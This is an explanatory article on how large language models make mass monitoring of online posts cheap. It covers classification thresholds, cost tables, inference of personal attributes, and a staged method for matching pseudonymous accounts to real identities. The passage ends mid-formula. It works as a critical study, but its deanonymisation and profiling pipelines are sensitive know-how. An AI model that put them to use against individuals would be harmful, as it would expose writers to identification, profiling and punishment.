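# Language models and the mass monitoring of online speech

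## What mass monitoring of online speech is and what language models change

Mass monitoring of online speech is the systematic reading of many people's posts and comments without prior suspicion of each person. Police forces, intelligence services, immigration authorities and private employers all do some of it. Targeted monitoring starts from a specific suspicion about a named person or group. A detective who reads the posts of a man accused of threatening a judge is doing targeted monitoring, whereas an agency that collects every post about the judge to look for suspects is doing mass monitoring.

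For most of the internet's history, software could gather and store posts in bulk, but people had to read them. Large language models (LLMs) can do much of that reading. An LLM is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can follow written instructions to read, label, summarise or write text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. LLMs take in text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so anyone can work out in advance what it will cost to have a million posts read.

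Some of this reading serves aims that few people would object to. The *Analyst's Desktop Binder* (2011) is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) manual for the staff who watched news and social media for the department and its operations centre. It lists disease outbreaks, bomb threats, mass shootings, wildfires and chemical spills as things to look for, and witnesses to a flood may well post about it before any official has filed a report. But one of the manual's five kinds of critical information is media reports that "reflect adversely on DHS and response activities". An analyst could use the same tools to follow a hurricane and criticism of how the department handled it.

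Programmes meant to give officials "situational awareness", a general picture of what is going on, tend to have few safeguards and often end up monitoring political movements, according to Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*. Its examples include the Boston police, who tracked posts by Black Lives Matter protesters and labelled online speech about Muslim religious practice "extremist" without any evidence of violence.

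### From a post to its consequences

To monitor online speech, somebody collects posts, and a person or a program then classifies them by assigning each to a category such as "threat" or "criticism of the agency". Precision and recall measure how well the classification works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of all the posts sought that the system finds. Suppose a million posts contain 60 real threats, and a system flags 100 posts, of which 30 are real threats. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 50%. The base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everything examined, is 60 in a million. When the base rate is that low, even a tiny error rate on harmless posts produces more false alarms than correct flags.

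Labels on single posts matter more once someone groups them by author. A profile is a record, assembled from many posts, of what one person has stated or what a reader infers about them. Many people post under a pseudonym, a lasting name that is not their real one, so a profile may have no legal identity attached until someone links the account to a real person or to that person's other accounts. This linking is called deanonymisation. Officials can then act on the profile, for instance by refusing a visa or opening an investigation.

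Finally, monitoring also affects everyone else who writes online. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they fear being watched or punished. It can occur even if no official ever reads what they write. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) forecasts an extreme form of this effect, in which systems would immediately detect and fine every small breach of any rule, discouraging the nonconformity on which social change depends.

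### How monitors obtain posts

Most of the speech at issue is public. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), noted in 2023 that the US government generally needs a warrant to monitor private communications, though there are plenty of exceptions. That requirement doesn't apply to public posts, which both DHS and the FBI collect.

The simplest way to collect posts is through a platform's own programming interface, which lets outside software request them in bulk, usually for a fee and on the platform's terms. Scraping avoids those terms by using a crawler, a program that loads public pages much as a browser would and copies their contents. During the first Trump administration, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, planned a crawler that would cover Twitter, Facebook, LinkedIn, blogs, academic websites,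 conferences and public hearings, according to *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019). The agency wanted to use only free, public sources and to reach them through "unattributed computers", presumably machines that a site's owner could not trace to the government.

Agencies can also buy the whole service. ICE searches most major platforms through a product called SocialNet and has a contract with Zignal Labs for a monitoring system. Kiowa County Press' *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* describes the Zignal system as "AI-powered", a term that doesn't specify the kind of AI. Under the plan in the article, contractors would scrape public posts for ICE. They could also correlate the posts with commercial data, according to eNews Park Forest's printing of the same article.

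Much of that commercial data comes from data brokers, companies that gather personal details from apps, purchases and public records and sell them. When a government buys this data instead of obtaining it by legal order, lawyers call it commercially available information. According to Salon (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress on 18 March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data, including location histories. A location history contains no speech, but it can help identify who wrote an anonymous post. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) warned that the government wants to use AI to analyse such purchased data.

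Governments can also require people to disclose their accounts. The United States requires nearly all visa applicants to list their social media names, a rule that affects about 15 million people a year, according to Just Security. A newer rule tells applicants to make their profiles public. It began with student and exchange visas in June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *US Visa Applicants Ordered to Make All Social Media Accounts Public* (2026), and spread to more than a dozen categories. On 1 October 2026, the State Department added foreign journalists and professionals who enter under the North American trade agreement, according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). Making a profile public can also expose the applicant's friends, because their comments on it become readable too.

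Travellers who need no visa may also have to disclose their social media. About 14.5 million people a year apply for the electronic travel permit used instead of a visa, and the social media question on that application is optional, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute that objects to a plan to make it compulsory. AIP (2026), the American Institute of Physics, reports that the plan covers five years of social media information. VisasNews (2026) reported that the border agency was still working through some 2,000 public comments on the plan in spring 2026. DHS has proposed a similar demand for people who apply for immigration benefits from inside the country, which the Brennan Center (2025) also opposed. All these rules are useful to a monitoring agency because applicants who list their accounts link them to their real identities, so the agency doesn't have to deanonymise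 them.

### Keyword alerts and human readers

Under the older method, software scans a stream of posts for words on a list, and a person reads the matches. Better versions look for several words close together, or for their synonyms, Stanley wrote. The list in the Department of Homeland Security manual has hundreds of entries, including "dirty bomb", "anthrax" and "suicide attack", but also "cops", "cloud", "snow", "sick", "help" and "pork". The manual lists "pork" with terms for swine flu and "cloud" with terms for chemical and nuclear accidents. A keyword search can't use that context, so on an ordinary day those two words mostly match posts about food and the weather.

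People did all the work after the match. A DHS analyst who found something placed it in one of 14 categories and used a five-level chart to decide how fast to send it. A report of an explosion in the New York subway went out at once, while a change in passport policy could wait. The analyst also checked whether the source needed corroboration. A major newspaper usually didn't, but even a serious blog needed confirmation from a major outlet. Items with a "negative spin" on the department went to management first. These steps aren't difficult, but each takes a person's time, so the number of staff limits how many posts they can consider properly.

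China responded by hiring more readers. In 2013, more than two million people there monitored the web for a living, on state and commercial payrolls, according to a Beijing News count reported in the BBC's *China employs two million microblog monitors state media say*. Gizmodo, quoting the BBC's translation, described how an analyst opens an application, types in keywords specified by clients, and collects the negative opinions that come up. Sina Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging service, carried 100 million messages a day at the time, or about 50 per monitor. The real load was probably higher, because the monitors also had to cover the rest of the web and the headcount, which comes from state media, may be inflated. Still, the estimate gives an idea of how many people would have to be employed to read nearly everything.

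The United States ran into the same limit in 2018. ICE had asked industry for machine-learning software that would monitor immigrants continuously and return a red or green light on each visa applicant, partly by predicting who would contribute to society. Fifty-two technologists wrote to object that no algorithm could make such judgements accurately or ethically. ICE dropped the request that May without addressing their argument, saying instead that it could find no "out of the box" product good enough. Sharma reports that General Dynamics then won a contract worth $113 million to supply 180 analysts, with training and management, which comes to roughly $630,000 per analyst over the life of the contract. The analysts were to screen the social media of people whom DHS had already identified as leads. The cost of human analysts had thus pushed a plan to watch everyone back towards a shortlist.

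Besides costing money, human readers get bored, as Stanley pointed out, especially when searching masses of ordinary material for something very rare. Commercial tools spared them little of this work. Just Security found that many of the popular ones still relied on key words and phrases, and so had trouble telling a threat from a conversation about a video game.

### Surveillance, spying and the price of attention

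The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the best-known description of this bottleneck in his December 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, published on his site Schneier on Security. He imagines hiring a private detective to watch someone. Surveillance would show where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. Spying, by tapping their phone or hiding a bug in their car, would show what they said.

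Surveillance and spying both used to be expensive. Phones, payment cards and apps then made surveillance nearly free, because they record people's movements and contacts as part of how they work. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Censoring posts by keyword, as China did, was coarse and easy to get around.

Schneier argues that generative AI can listen to conversations in place of people. It can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. An official can then search stored speech without having picked a suspect beforehand, to find out who has discussed a given subject in the past month, who plans to attend a protest, or who passes similar instructions to the same group of people and so probably leads it. Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but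 he replies that people do too, and that AI, unlike a person, can be copied a million times.

Schneier was writing about phone calls and microphones as much as the web, and his argument about private conversations still depends on someone obtaining the recordings. Public posts need no wiretap because they are already available as text. Only an affordable way to read them was missing, so his prediction should come true for them first. Three years later, in the law journal article *AI and Spying* (2026), he repeated the distinction and still described the era of mass spying as one "we are about to enter".

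### What a model adds to a keyword list

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written for the AI company DeepMind before ChatGPT existed, listed 21 risks. One was that a state would use a model to find political dissent at scale. In an invented example, a user tells a model to flag any content that criticises the government, and the model complies. The paper argued that a language model can learn to recognise a type of text from only a few examples. Sifting text at that scale had previously taken "millions of human analysts". The paper classed the risk as "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet shown it happening.

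Stanley tried this on a very small scale in 2023. He asked ChatGPT how suspicious it was to say "I really hate the president", and it sensibly replied that disliking politicians is a normal part of free speech, but that specific threats would be another matter. He then gave it a list of statements, which it scored for suspiciousness from 1 to 10. Finally, he gave it published letters to the editor and asked how favourable each was to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013. He judged the ratings "quite accurate" but gave no figures, so the evidence for their accuracy is anecdotal. The trial did show that a policy analyst could build a detector of political sympathies just by typing a request in English. A keyword list could not have done this, because a letter can praise Snowden or condemn him in much the same vocabulary.

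Stanley was less sure whether a language model would flag fewer innocent people. A model can ignore a harmless use of "bomb" that would trigger a keyword alert. But it can also connect "fertilizer" with "truck", two words that a keyword scanner might ignore, and flag a farmer. Reviewers may also trust a model's warning more than a keyword alert because the model is more sophisticated. Stanley acknowledged that people misread statements too. One statement on his list was a real tweet from 2012 by a British tourist, Leigh Van Bryan, who used "destroy" as slang for partying in America. Federal agents held him and a friend for 12 hours. They searched the pair's suitcases for shovels because Van Bryan had also joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe.

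His larger worry was the number of posts that would be read. Once monitoring was cheap, institutions that had never thought it worth the money would take it up, and reading more posts would mean wrongly flagging more people, even if the posts were read more accurately.

The models have since taken on work that used to need a specialist. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) describes studies in which they matched pseudonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified a writer's native language. Nico Dekens, an executive at the intelligence software company ShadowDragon, told the magazine that the models are "doing what a competent investigator would do". The supply of competent investigators had previously limited how many posts by strangers could be read.

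Evidence that governments use language models in particular to monitor online speech is weaker than the talk of "AI" suggests. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) noted that contractors advertise that they can scan millions of posts and summarise the findings with AI, and a vendor would probably now use a language model for the summaries. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE has sought contractors to supply daily summaries of "negative references to ICE", but does not mention language models. The Pentagon has signed deals to run commercial LLMs on its classified networks, Just Security reported in July 2026. Those deals make the models available to military intelligence staff, but do not prove that anyone there has used them on Americans' posts.

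## How a model labels posts and what it costs

The clearest accounts of how a language model labels posts come from companies that moderate content rather than agencies that monitor it. These companies use the model to find posts that break their rules. An agency could follow the same steps and change only what it asks the model to find.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure they use at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Software combines an instruction, a written policy and the post into one prompt. Their sample prompt also includes account details, such as the name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a reason, a label and a probability *p* that the post violates the policy. The operator chooses a threshold *τ* between 0 and 1, and the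 system flags the post if *p* ≥ *τ*.

Suppose the criterion is "threatens violence against a judge" and someone has written that a certain judge needs to be taught a lesson. The model might output the reason that the post names no violent act, then the label "no" and a probability of 0.3 that the post meets the criterion. If the threshold is 0.2, the post goes into the queue for an analyst, but if it is 0.5, no analyst will see it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Liu and colleagues set their threshold by running the model on posts that people have already labelled and picking the value that gives the balance they want between the two.

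In practice, the threshold gives less control than this suggests. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues got a more useful spread of scores by averaging many runs of the same prompt, but each extra run costs money.

An officer may also learn very little about why a model flagged a post by reading its explanation, even a fluent one. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models first trained on worked examples kept writing full explanations, but these were often plausible stories that fitted the label and had little basis in the policy.

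### A new sentence instead of a new training set

Older classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of posts by hand, and a program learns whatever distinguishes posts with one label from posts with another. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the program never receives the written policy and has to infer it from the labels. Chen, Beland and colleagues built a set of 30,000 hand-coded posts to train classifiers for violent threats (*Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, 2025). Most of that work would be useless for finding calls to block a road.

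Labels are slow to produce, too. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need correcting. Liu and colleagues estimate that going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and raises the labelling cost tenfold or more. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a paper on moderating images and video, estimates that each policy change in an older system requires weeks of collecting data, labelling it and retraining the model.

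With a language model, the operator changes the target by editing the prompt. The model that OpenAI released in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and give it any policy. One person at an agency could, within minutes, switch the model from finding bomb threats to finding complaints about the agency's director. Under the old method, that change would have involved policy staff, reviewers and engineers, any of whom might have asked what it was for.

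That person won't know how well the new sentence works. *Case as Judge* (2026), another moderation paper, warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the decision on the same post. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its model. The only way to find out is to label some posts by hand and compare those labels with the model's. Nothing forces an operator to do this, even though it takes much less work than building a training set. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, hand-coded 300 posts to check a filter that it then used on millions.

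### Filtering cheaply first

Strong models are expensive, so operators often put a cheap filter in front of them. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and tunes them for high recall. Only the content they flag goes to a larger model, which reasons through the policy. The immigration study similarly collected posts by keyword, then used Gemma2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, to check whether each post was about immigration and, if so, whether it concerned the United States. This left 4,651,275 posts.

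A second pass can also remove some false positives. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) tested a two-stage system on 7,525 Instagram messages. The first stage flagged 156 harmless messages, and the second reduced that number to 109.

Later stages cannot recover a post that the filter discards. If the filter finds 95% of the relevant posts, and the strong model recognises 90% of those that reach it, the system finds 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. This is why OpenAI tunes its first stage for recall, and why a keyword list makes a poor first stage for any subject that people discuss in slang.

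### Slang and code words

*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of models with keyword lists. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wanted to follow the US overdose crisis through public posts. Opioid slang is hard to search for because the words also have ordinary uses. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, "fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, and some users write just "h" for heroin. The researchers compared lists of drug terms with GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model reasoned step by step about a batch of tweets and then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each one.

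One task was to sort tweets that contained an ambiguous word. Of 5,895 tweets with "smack" in them, only 28 were about opioids, so a keyword search would have a precision of 0.5%. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets and was right about 25 of them, for a precision of 83% and a recall of 89%. Gemini found 27 of the 28 but also flagged 45 others, for a precision of 38%. The human labeller had marked 25 of those 45 as unsure. "Fenty" was easier, and neither GPT model raised a false alarm on it. "Lean", which is an everyday verb as well as a codeine drink, was harder, and about half of GPT-4's flags were right.

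In another task, the models had to find opioid posts among tweets by people in New York and California, without any keyword filtering beforehand. The comparison was closer in this task. The models' recall ranged from 69% to 97%, while the highest recall among six published word lists was 39%. But four of the lists had higher precision than any model, because a tweet that contains an unmistakable drug name is nearly always about the drug. The lists failed mainly because they lacked relevant terms. Only one included "norcos", a nickname for a common painkiller, and the list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration lacked both "fentanyl" and "opioid".

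The recall figures in this second task are probably too high. The collection was too large to label entirely by hand, so Carpenter and colleagues labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related or unsure and only samples of the rest, including 1,500 that it had marked as unrelated. This left more than 260,000 tweets unlabelled. A single missed post in the sample of 1,500 could represent a hundred or more among the unlabelled tweets, in which case recall across the whole collection could be far lower than 69%.

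The third task matters most for people who speak in code to avoid being found. The researchers took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, and replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon to imitate slang that was new to the models. Average recall fell to 59%, but precision stayed at 98%. The models could often infer an invented word's meaning from the rest of the sentence, so a new code word alone is weak protection. People who disguised the whole sentence would presumably be harder to catch, but the test changed only the slang.

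Human labels were an imperfect standard for judging the models. Two of the researchers independently labelled 2,000 tweets and reached only moderate agreement when "unsure" was an option. In one case, all four models flagged a tweet mentioning "actavis" that the human labeller and every word list had not flagged. Actavis is the name of a company that used to make codeine cough syrup, so the models were probably right.

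Carpenter and colleagues wrote that they "only condone monitoring at the population level", to guide treatment and prevention. They strongly oppose, on ethical grounds, using language models to censor, profile or criminalise individuals. They also argue that no method can tell from posts whether somebody takes opioids, since anything a person writes online may be untrue. But their method has no technical feature that limits it to population-level monitoring, because it labels each tweet and each tweet belongs to an account.

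### Irony, politics and threats

It is fairly easy to tell whether a post mentions a drug. A monitor with political aims would want to know what the writer thinks of a government, a law or a leader, which researchers call stance detection. Irony makes this hard. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!", which could be sincere or sarcastic. A keyword list can't distinguish the two, and often a model can't either.

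*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four mid-sized open-weight models identify the stance of tweets about politicians, the pandemic, company mergers and other subjects. It scored the models by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. It averaged F1 over the possible stances so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Given only the tweet and the subject, the best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scored between 60 and 65 out of 100 on three English collections and 45 on a German one. Such scores may be good enough to follow a trend in opinion, but they are a poor basis for judging any one writer.

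The gap between English and German doesn't prove that the model reads German badly, because about 80% of the German tweets took no side and the English and German tweets covered different subjects. Evidence on other languages is thin. A model is more practical than a keyword list, which somebody must rebuild for each language, and *Summarize, Judge, Refine* describes summarising material from any language in a common one before judging it. But accuracy must be checked in each language, and some languages have barely any test material. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found that two early open-weight models, Mistral and Llama-2, beat older methods at picking out threats, even when threats made up a small part of the data. It also noted that threatening texts are scarce, particularly in languages with little digitised writing.

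Beck and colleagues also found that giving the model a short description of the subject usually helped. Adding up to ten other tweets by the same person often didn't, and when this caused errors, the model tended to assign an opinion to a tweet that expressed none. Such errors are bad for a monitoring agency because they label bystanders as critics.

Sucu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had seven models label posts from an old political forum as left or right. From one post alone, the models were right 34% to 42.5% of the time. Random guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time, so the models probably declined to pick a side on many posts. With a summary of the author's past posts, accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74%. The findings probably differ because the two papers measured different things. Beck and colleagues checked the models against what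 each tweet expressed, while Sucu and colleagues checked them against the party or leaning that each author had declared. Someone's history is good evidence of which side they are on, but it may mislead a reader about what they meant in a particular post. Other kinds of program can use such evidence too. Sucu and colleagues cite one from 2008 that reached 68% by combining simple word statistics with a map of who quoted whom.

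A technique that improves accuracy on one task can reduce it on another. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95% to 100% on the opioid study's 100 practice tweets, but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's stance scores by about nine points on two of the English collections. Asking the model to reconsider improved the German stance labels but made the opioid labels worse. The newest models would probably score higher on all these tests, but an operator would still have to test each new criterion separately.

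### The price of reading everything

The cost of labelling follows from a short formula:

Cost = posts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Labeling one day of 500 million posts would cost $11,000 at illustrative prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. This assumes 200 input tokens for a brief criterion and the post, and 5 output tokens for the label, so each post costs $0.00002 for input and $0.000002 for output. For comparison, a random 1% sample of Twitter in September 2022 contained about 100 million tweets, according to Carpenter and colleagues, which implies some 330 million a day on the whole platform.

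Real prices give similar results. The table uses OpenAI's November 2026 rates, from its developer price list *Flagship models*, and Google's October 2026 rates.

| Model and terms | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 500 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative cheap model | $0.10 | $0.40 | $11,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $11,250 |
| GPT-6 Luna, results within eight hours | $0.06 | $0.30 | $6,750 |
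| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $36,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $900,000 |

Human readers who spent ten seconds on each post would need about 174,000 eight-hour shifts to read the same day's posts. Even at $10 an hour, this would cost nearly $14 million in wages, more than a thousand times the price of using GPT-6 Luna. The $113 million contract that supplied ICE with 180 analysts would pay for Luna to label that many posts every day for about 27 years.

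Having GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, read every post would cost $900,000 a day at the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and few agencies would spend that much. If Luna, a cheaper model, reads everything first and passes 1% of the posts to Astra, Astra's share costs $9,000 a day and the two stages together cost about $20,000.

These prices have been falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The worked example would have cost about $115,000 before the cut and $23,000 after it, and by November the cost had halved again. Carpenter and colleagues ran only GPT-4 on the 57,052 "lean" tweets because there were too many. GPT-6 Luna could label that many for less than $10, even with 200 tokens of reasoning for each.

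The example assumes that the model writes very little. If Luna wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each label, the daily bill would rise from $11,250 to $61,250, because output costs five times as much as input. A longer criterion would also raise the bill. Real moderation policies have exceptions and grades of severity, and sending a 2,000-token policy with every 50-token post would bring the bill to about $104,000. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that it has recently processed and kept, so an operator who qualified for that discount on the policy would pay about $14,000. Putting many posts into one prompt, as Carpenter and colleagues did, also spreads the cost of the instructions.

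### What the sum leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of having the model read the posts, and an agency has to get them first. Twitter used to offer its full stream, a 10% sample and a 1% sample at different prices. Beck and colleagues lost their academic access to Twitter while they were collecting data. They couldn't retrieve account details for about 80% of the tweets in the older English collections, because people had deleted the tweets or made their accounts private, or the platform had suspended the accounts. A buyer of the full stream might well pay more for the posts than for labeling them.

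Much online speech is audio, video or images. Google estimates that its transcription model costs about half a cent per minute of audio, so transcribing one minute of video costs as much as labelling more than 200 written posts with GPT-6 Luna. Images and silent footage need a model that can describe them. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* proposes converting such material into text summaries for a second model to judge, but warns that a general-purpose summary leaves out details that the right label depends on.

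Text is cheap to store. At a kilobyte each, 500 million posts take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk, although years of video would need a data centre. An agency would also have to pay engineers to keep the collection software working as platforms change, and people to label test samples whenever the criterion changes. An agency that ran an open-weight model itself would pay no fee per token but would have to buy or rent the processors.

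Human follow-up may be the largest cost left out of this calculation. If the system flags one post in a thousand, analysts receive 500,000 posts a day. Spending a minute on each would take about 1,040 eight-hour shifts. When the target posts are rare, analysts would spend most of that time on false alarms.

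## How posts become profiles and real names

A flagged post often comes with little more than an account name. Before an agency can act on it, somebody has to work out who wrote it, or at least what sort of person did. Some people state their age or home town in an older comment. Many more reveal such details without noticing, and a language model can pick up the hints with no more computing than it needs to read any other text.

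### Reading what a writer did not state

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about getting stuck at an intersection on their commute "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane, a manoeuvre associated mainly with Melbourne. The comment names no place, but GPT-4 could connect hook turns to Melbourne from its training data, and it placed the writer there. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a longer version in which the same writer remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which suggests an age of 45 to 50.

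Staab and colleagues tested how often such guesses are right, using 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles with each person's sex, age, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status, wherever they could tell. GPT-4 then read the comments, without the forum names that the human readers had seen, and made three guesses at each attribute. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of the three matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as the human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

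The test was easy. The researchers took the comments from 381 forums they had picked because people there were likely to reveal personal details, and they scored the model only where a human reader had been at least "quite certain" of the answer. That left 1,066 labels, or about two of the eight attributes per person. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 usually agreed with a confident human reader, who may have been wrong. The test didn't measure how well GPT-4 would do on people whose attributes a human reader can't infer.

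Governments are probably more interested in people's politics than in any other attribute, and people reveal their politics while talking about other things. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on religion, sport, music and other non-political subjects. They studied 3,511 members of the site Debate.org who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who were well-liked contributors to a conservative or a Democratic forum. The model guessed the party behind each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. A program then took a majority vote among the guesses with the highest confidence.

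GPT-4o inferred people's political leaning from their non-political text with an F1 score of 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org, where random guessing would score 0.5. Single texts gave only about 0.6 on either site, so most of the gain over chance on Reddit came from combining many weak guesses about the same person. Some clues were cultural, such as mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla, which now indicate political leaning. But everyone in the test supported one party or the other, so the model never had to recognise someone who supports neither. On a real platform, it would presumably assign a party to many such people.

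An operator may not have to collect the posts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models with web access could infer demographic details from a username alone, with moderate to high accuracy.

### The Netflix Prize attack

A description such as "woman, about 47, Melbourne" fits thousands of people, but each added detail shrinks the group quickly. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that a postcode, date of birth and sex together were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Anyone who has those details about an unnamed person can look for a match in a list that includes the same details alongside people's names.

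In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some anonymous Netflix customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using a handful of film ratings for each. Netflix had published a large set of customers' ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Obscure films helped most with the matching, because so many people have seen the popular ones. A later adaptation of the method gives a film that *c* people have rated the weight 1/log(1 + *c*), so a film with five ratings counts about five times as much as one with 10,000.

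Such attacks needed data already in a table, with the same columns for everyone. Forum posts lack that structure, so a pseudonymous account was mostly safe unless its owner was important enough for a skilled investigator to spend days on. LLM agents, models that can use tools and decide their own next step, have since outperformed the old method even on the tabular data it was designed for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix problem with as little information per person as possible. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching program.

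### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of the same attack on ordinary posts. They divide the attack into four stages, each of which can run with or without a language model, to measure what the model contributes. They did not publish their code or processed data.

In the extraction stage, a model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short summary of details that might identify its owner, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby. The search stage converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can then compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others almost instantly and return the closest 15 or 100.

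The right person is often on that shortlist but not at the top, so in the reasoning stage a model reads the shortlisted summaries and picks the most likely candidate. In some tests, the model could also decline to pick anyone, and a stronger model checked any pick it made. In the last stage, calibration, each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the operator keeps only matches above a threshold, trading recall for precision as with labels on single posts. For one test, Lermen and colleagues replaced the scores with a tournament in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one.

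The researchers tested the method on three kinds of match because people don't usually disclose their secret accounts, which makes it hard to find pairs of accounts known to belong to the same person.

In the most realistic test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. This simulates a search by someone who knows a person's name and wants to find what they write under a pseudonym. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News pages. A model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

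In another test, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, removed a year of comments around the split and tried to rejoin the halves from a pool of 10,000. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one. The hardest test used 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the main film forum and in smaller, more specialised ones. The method used only their opinions of films, and almost half had mentioned just one film in both places.

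| What the method had to match | Classical method: recall at 99% precision | Full LLM method: recall at 99% precision | Full LLM method: recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile and Hacker News account | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit history before and after a gap | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Film opinions in different Reddit forums | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

Embeddings alone don't explain the improvement. On the LinkedIn test, search without reasoning found only 4.4% of people at 99% precision, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist. (A passage on pool size in the same paper gives 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what looks like the same test, and doesn't explain the difference.)

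In the film test, users were much easier to find if they had written more. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When there may be nobody to find

In all the tests above, the right answer was somewhere in the pool. A real investigator has a bigger pool and no such guarantee.

Pool size turns out to matter less than one might expect. On the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, where *N* is the number of candidates:

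Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million, but nobody has tested pools of that size, and the actual rates may not follow the line.

The chance that no match exists is a bigger problem. Most people on LinkedIn have presumably never posted on Hacker News, and each of them is an opportunity to accuse a stranger. Let π be the share of the people searched for who do have an account in the pool. Then

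Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

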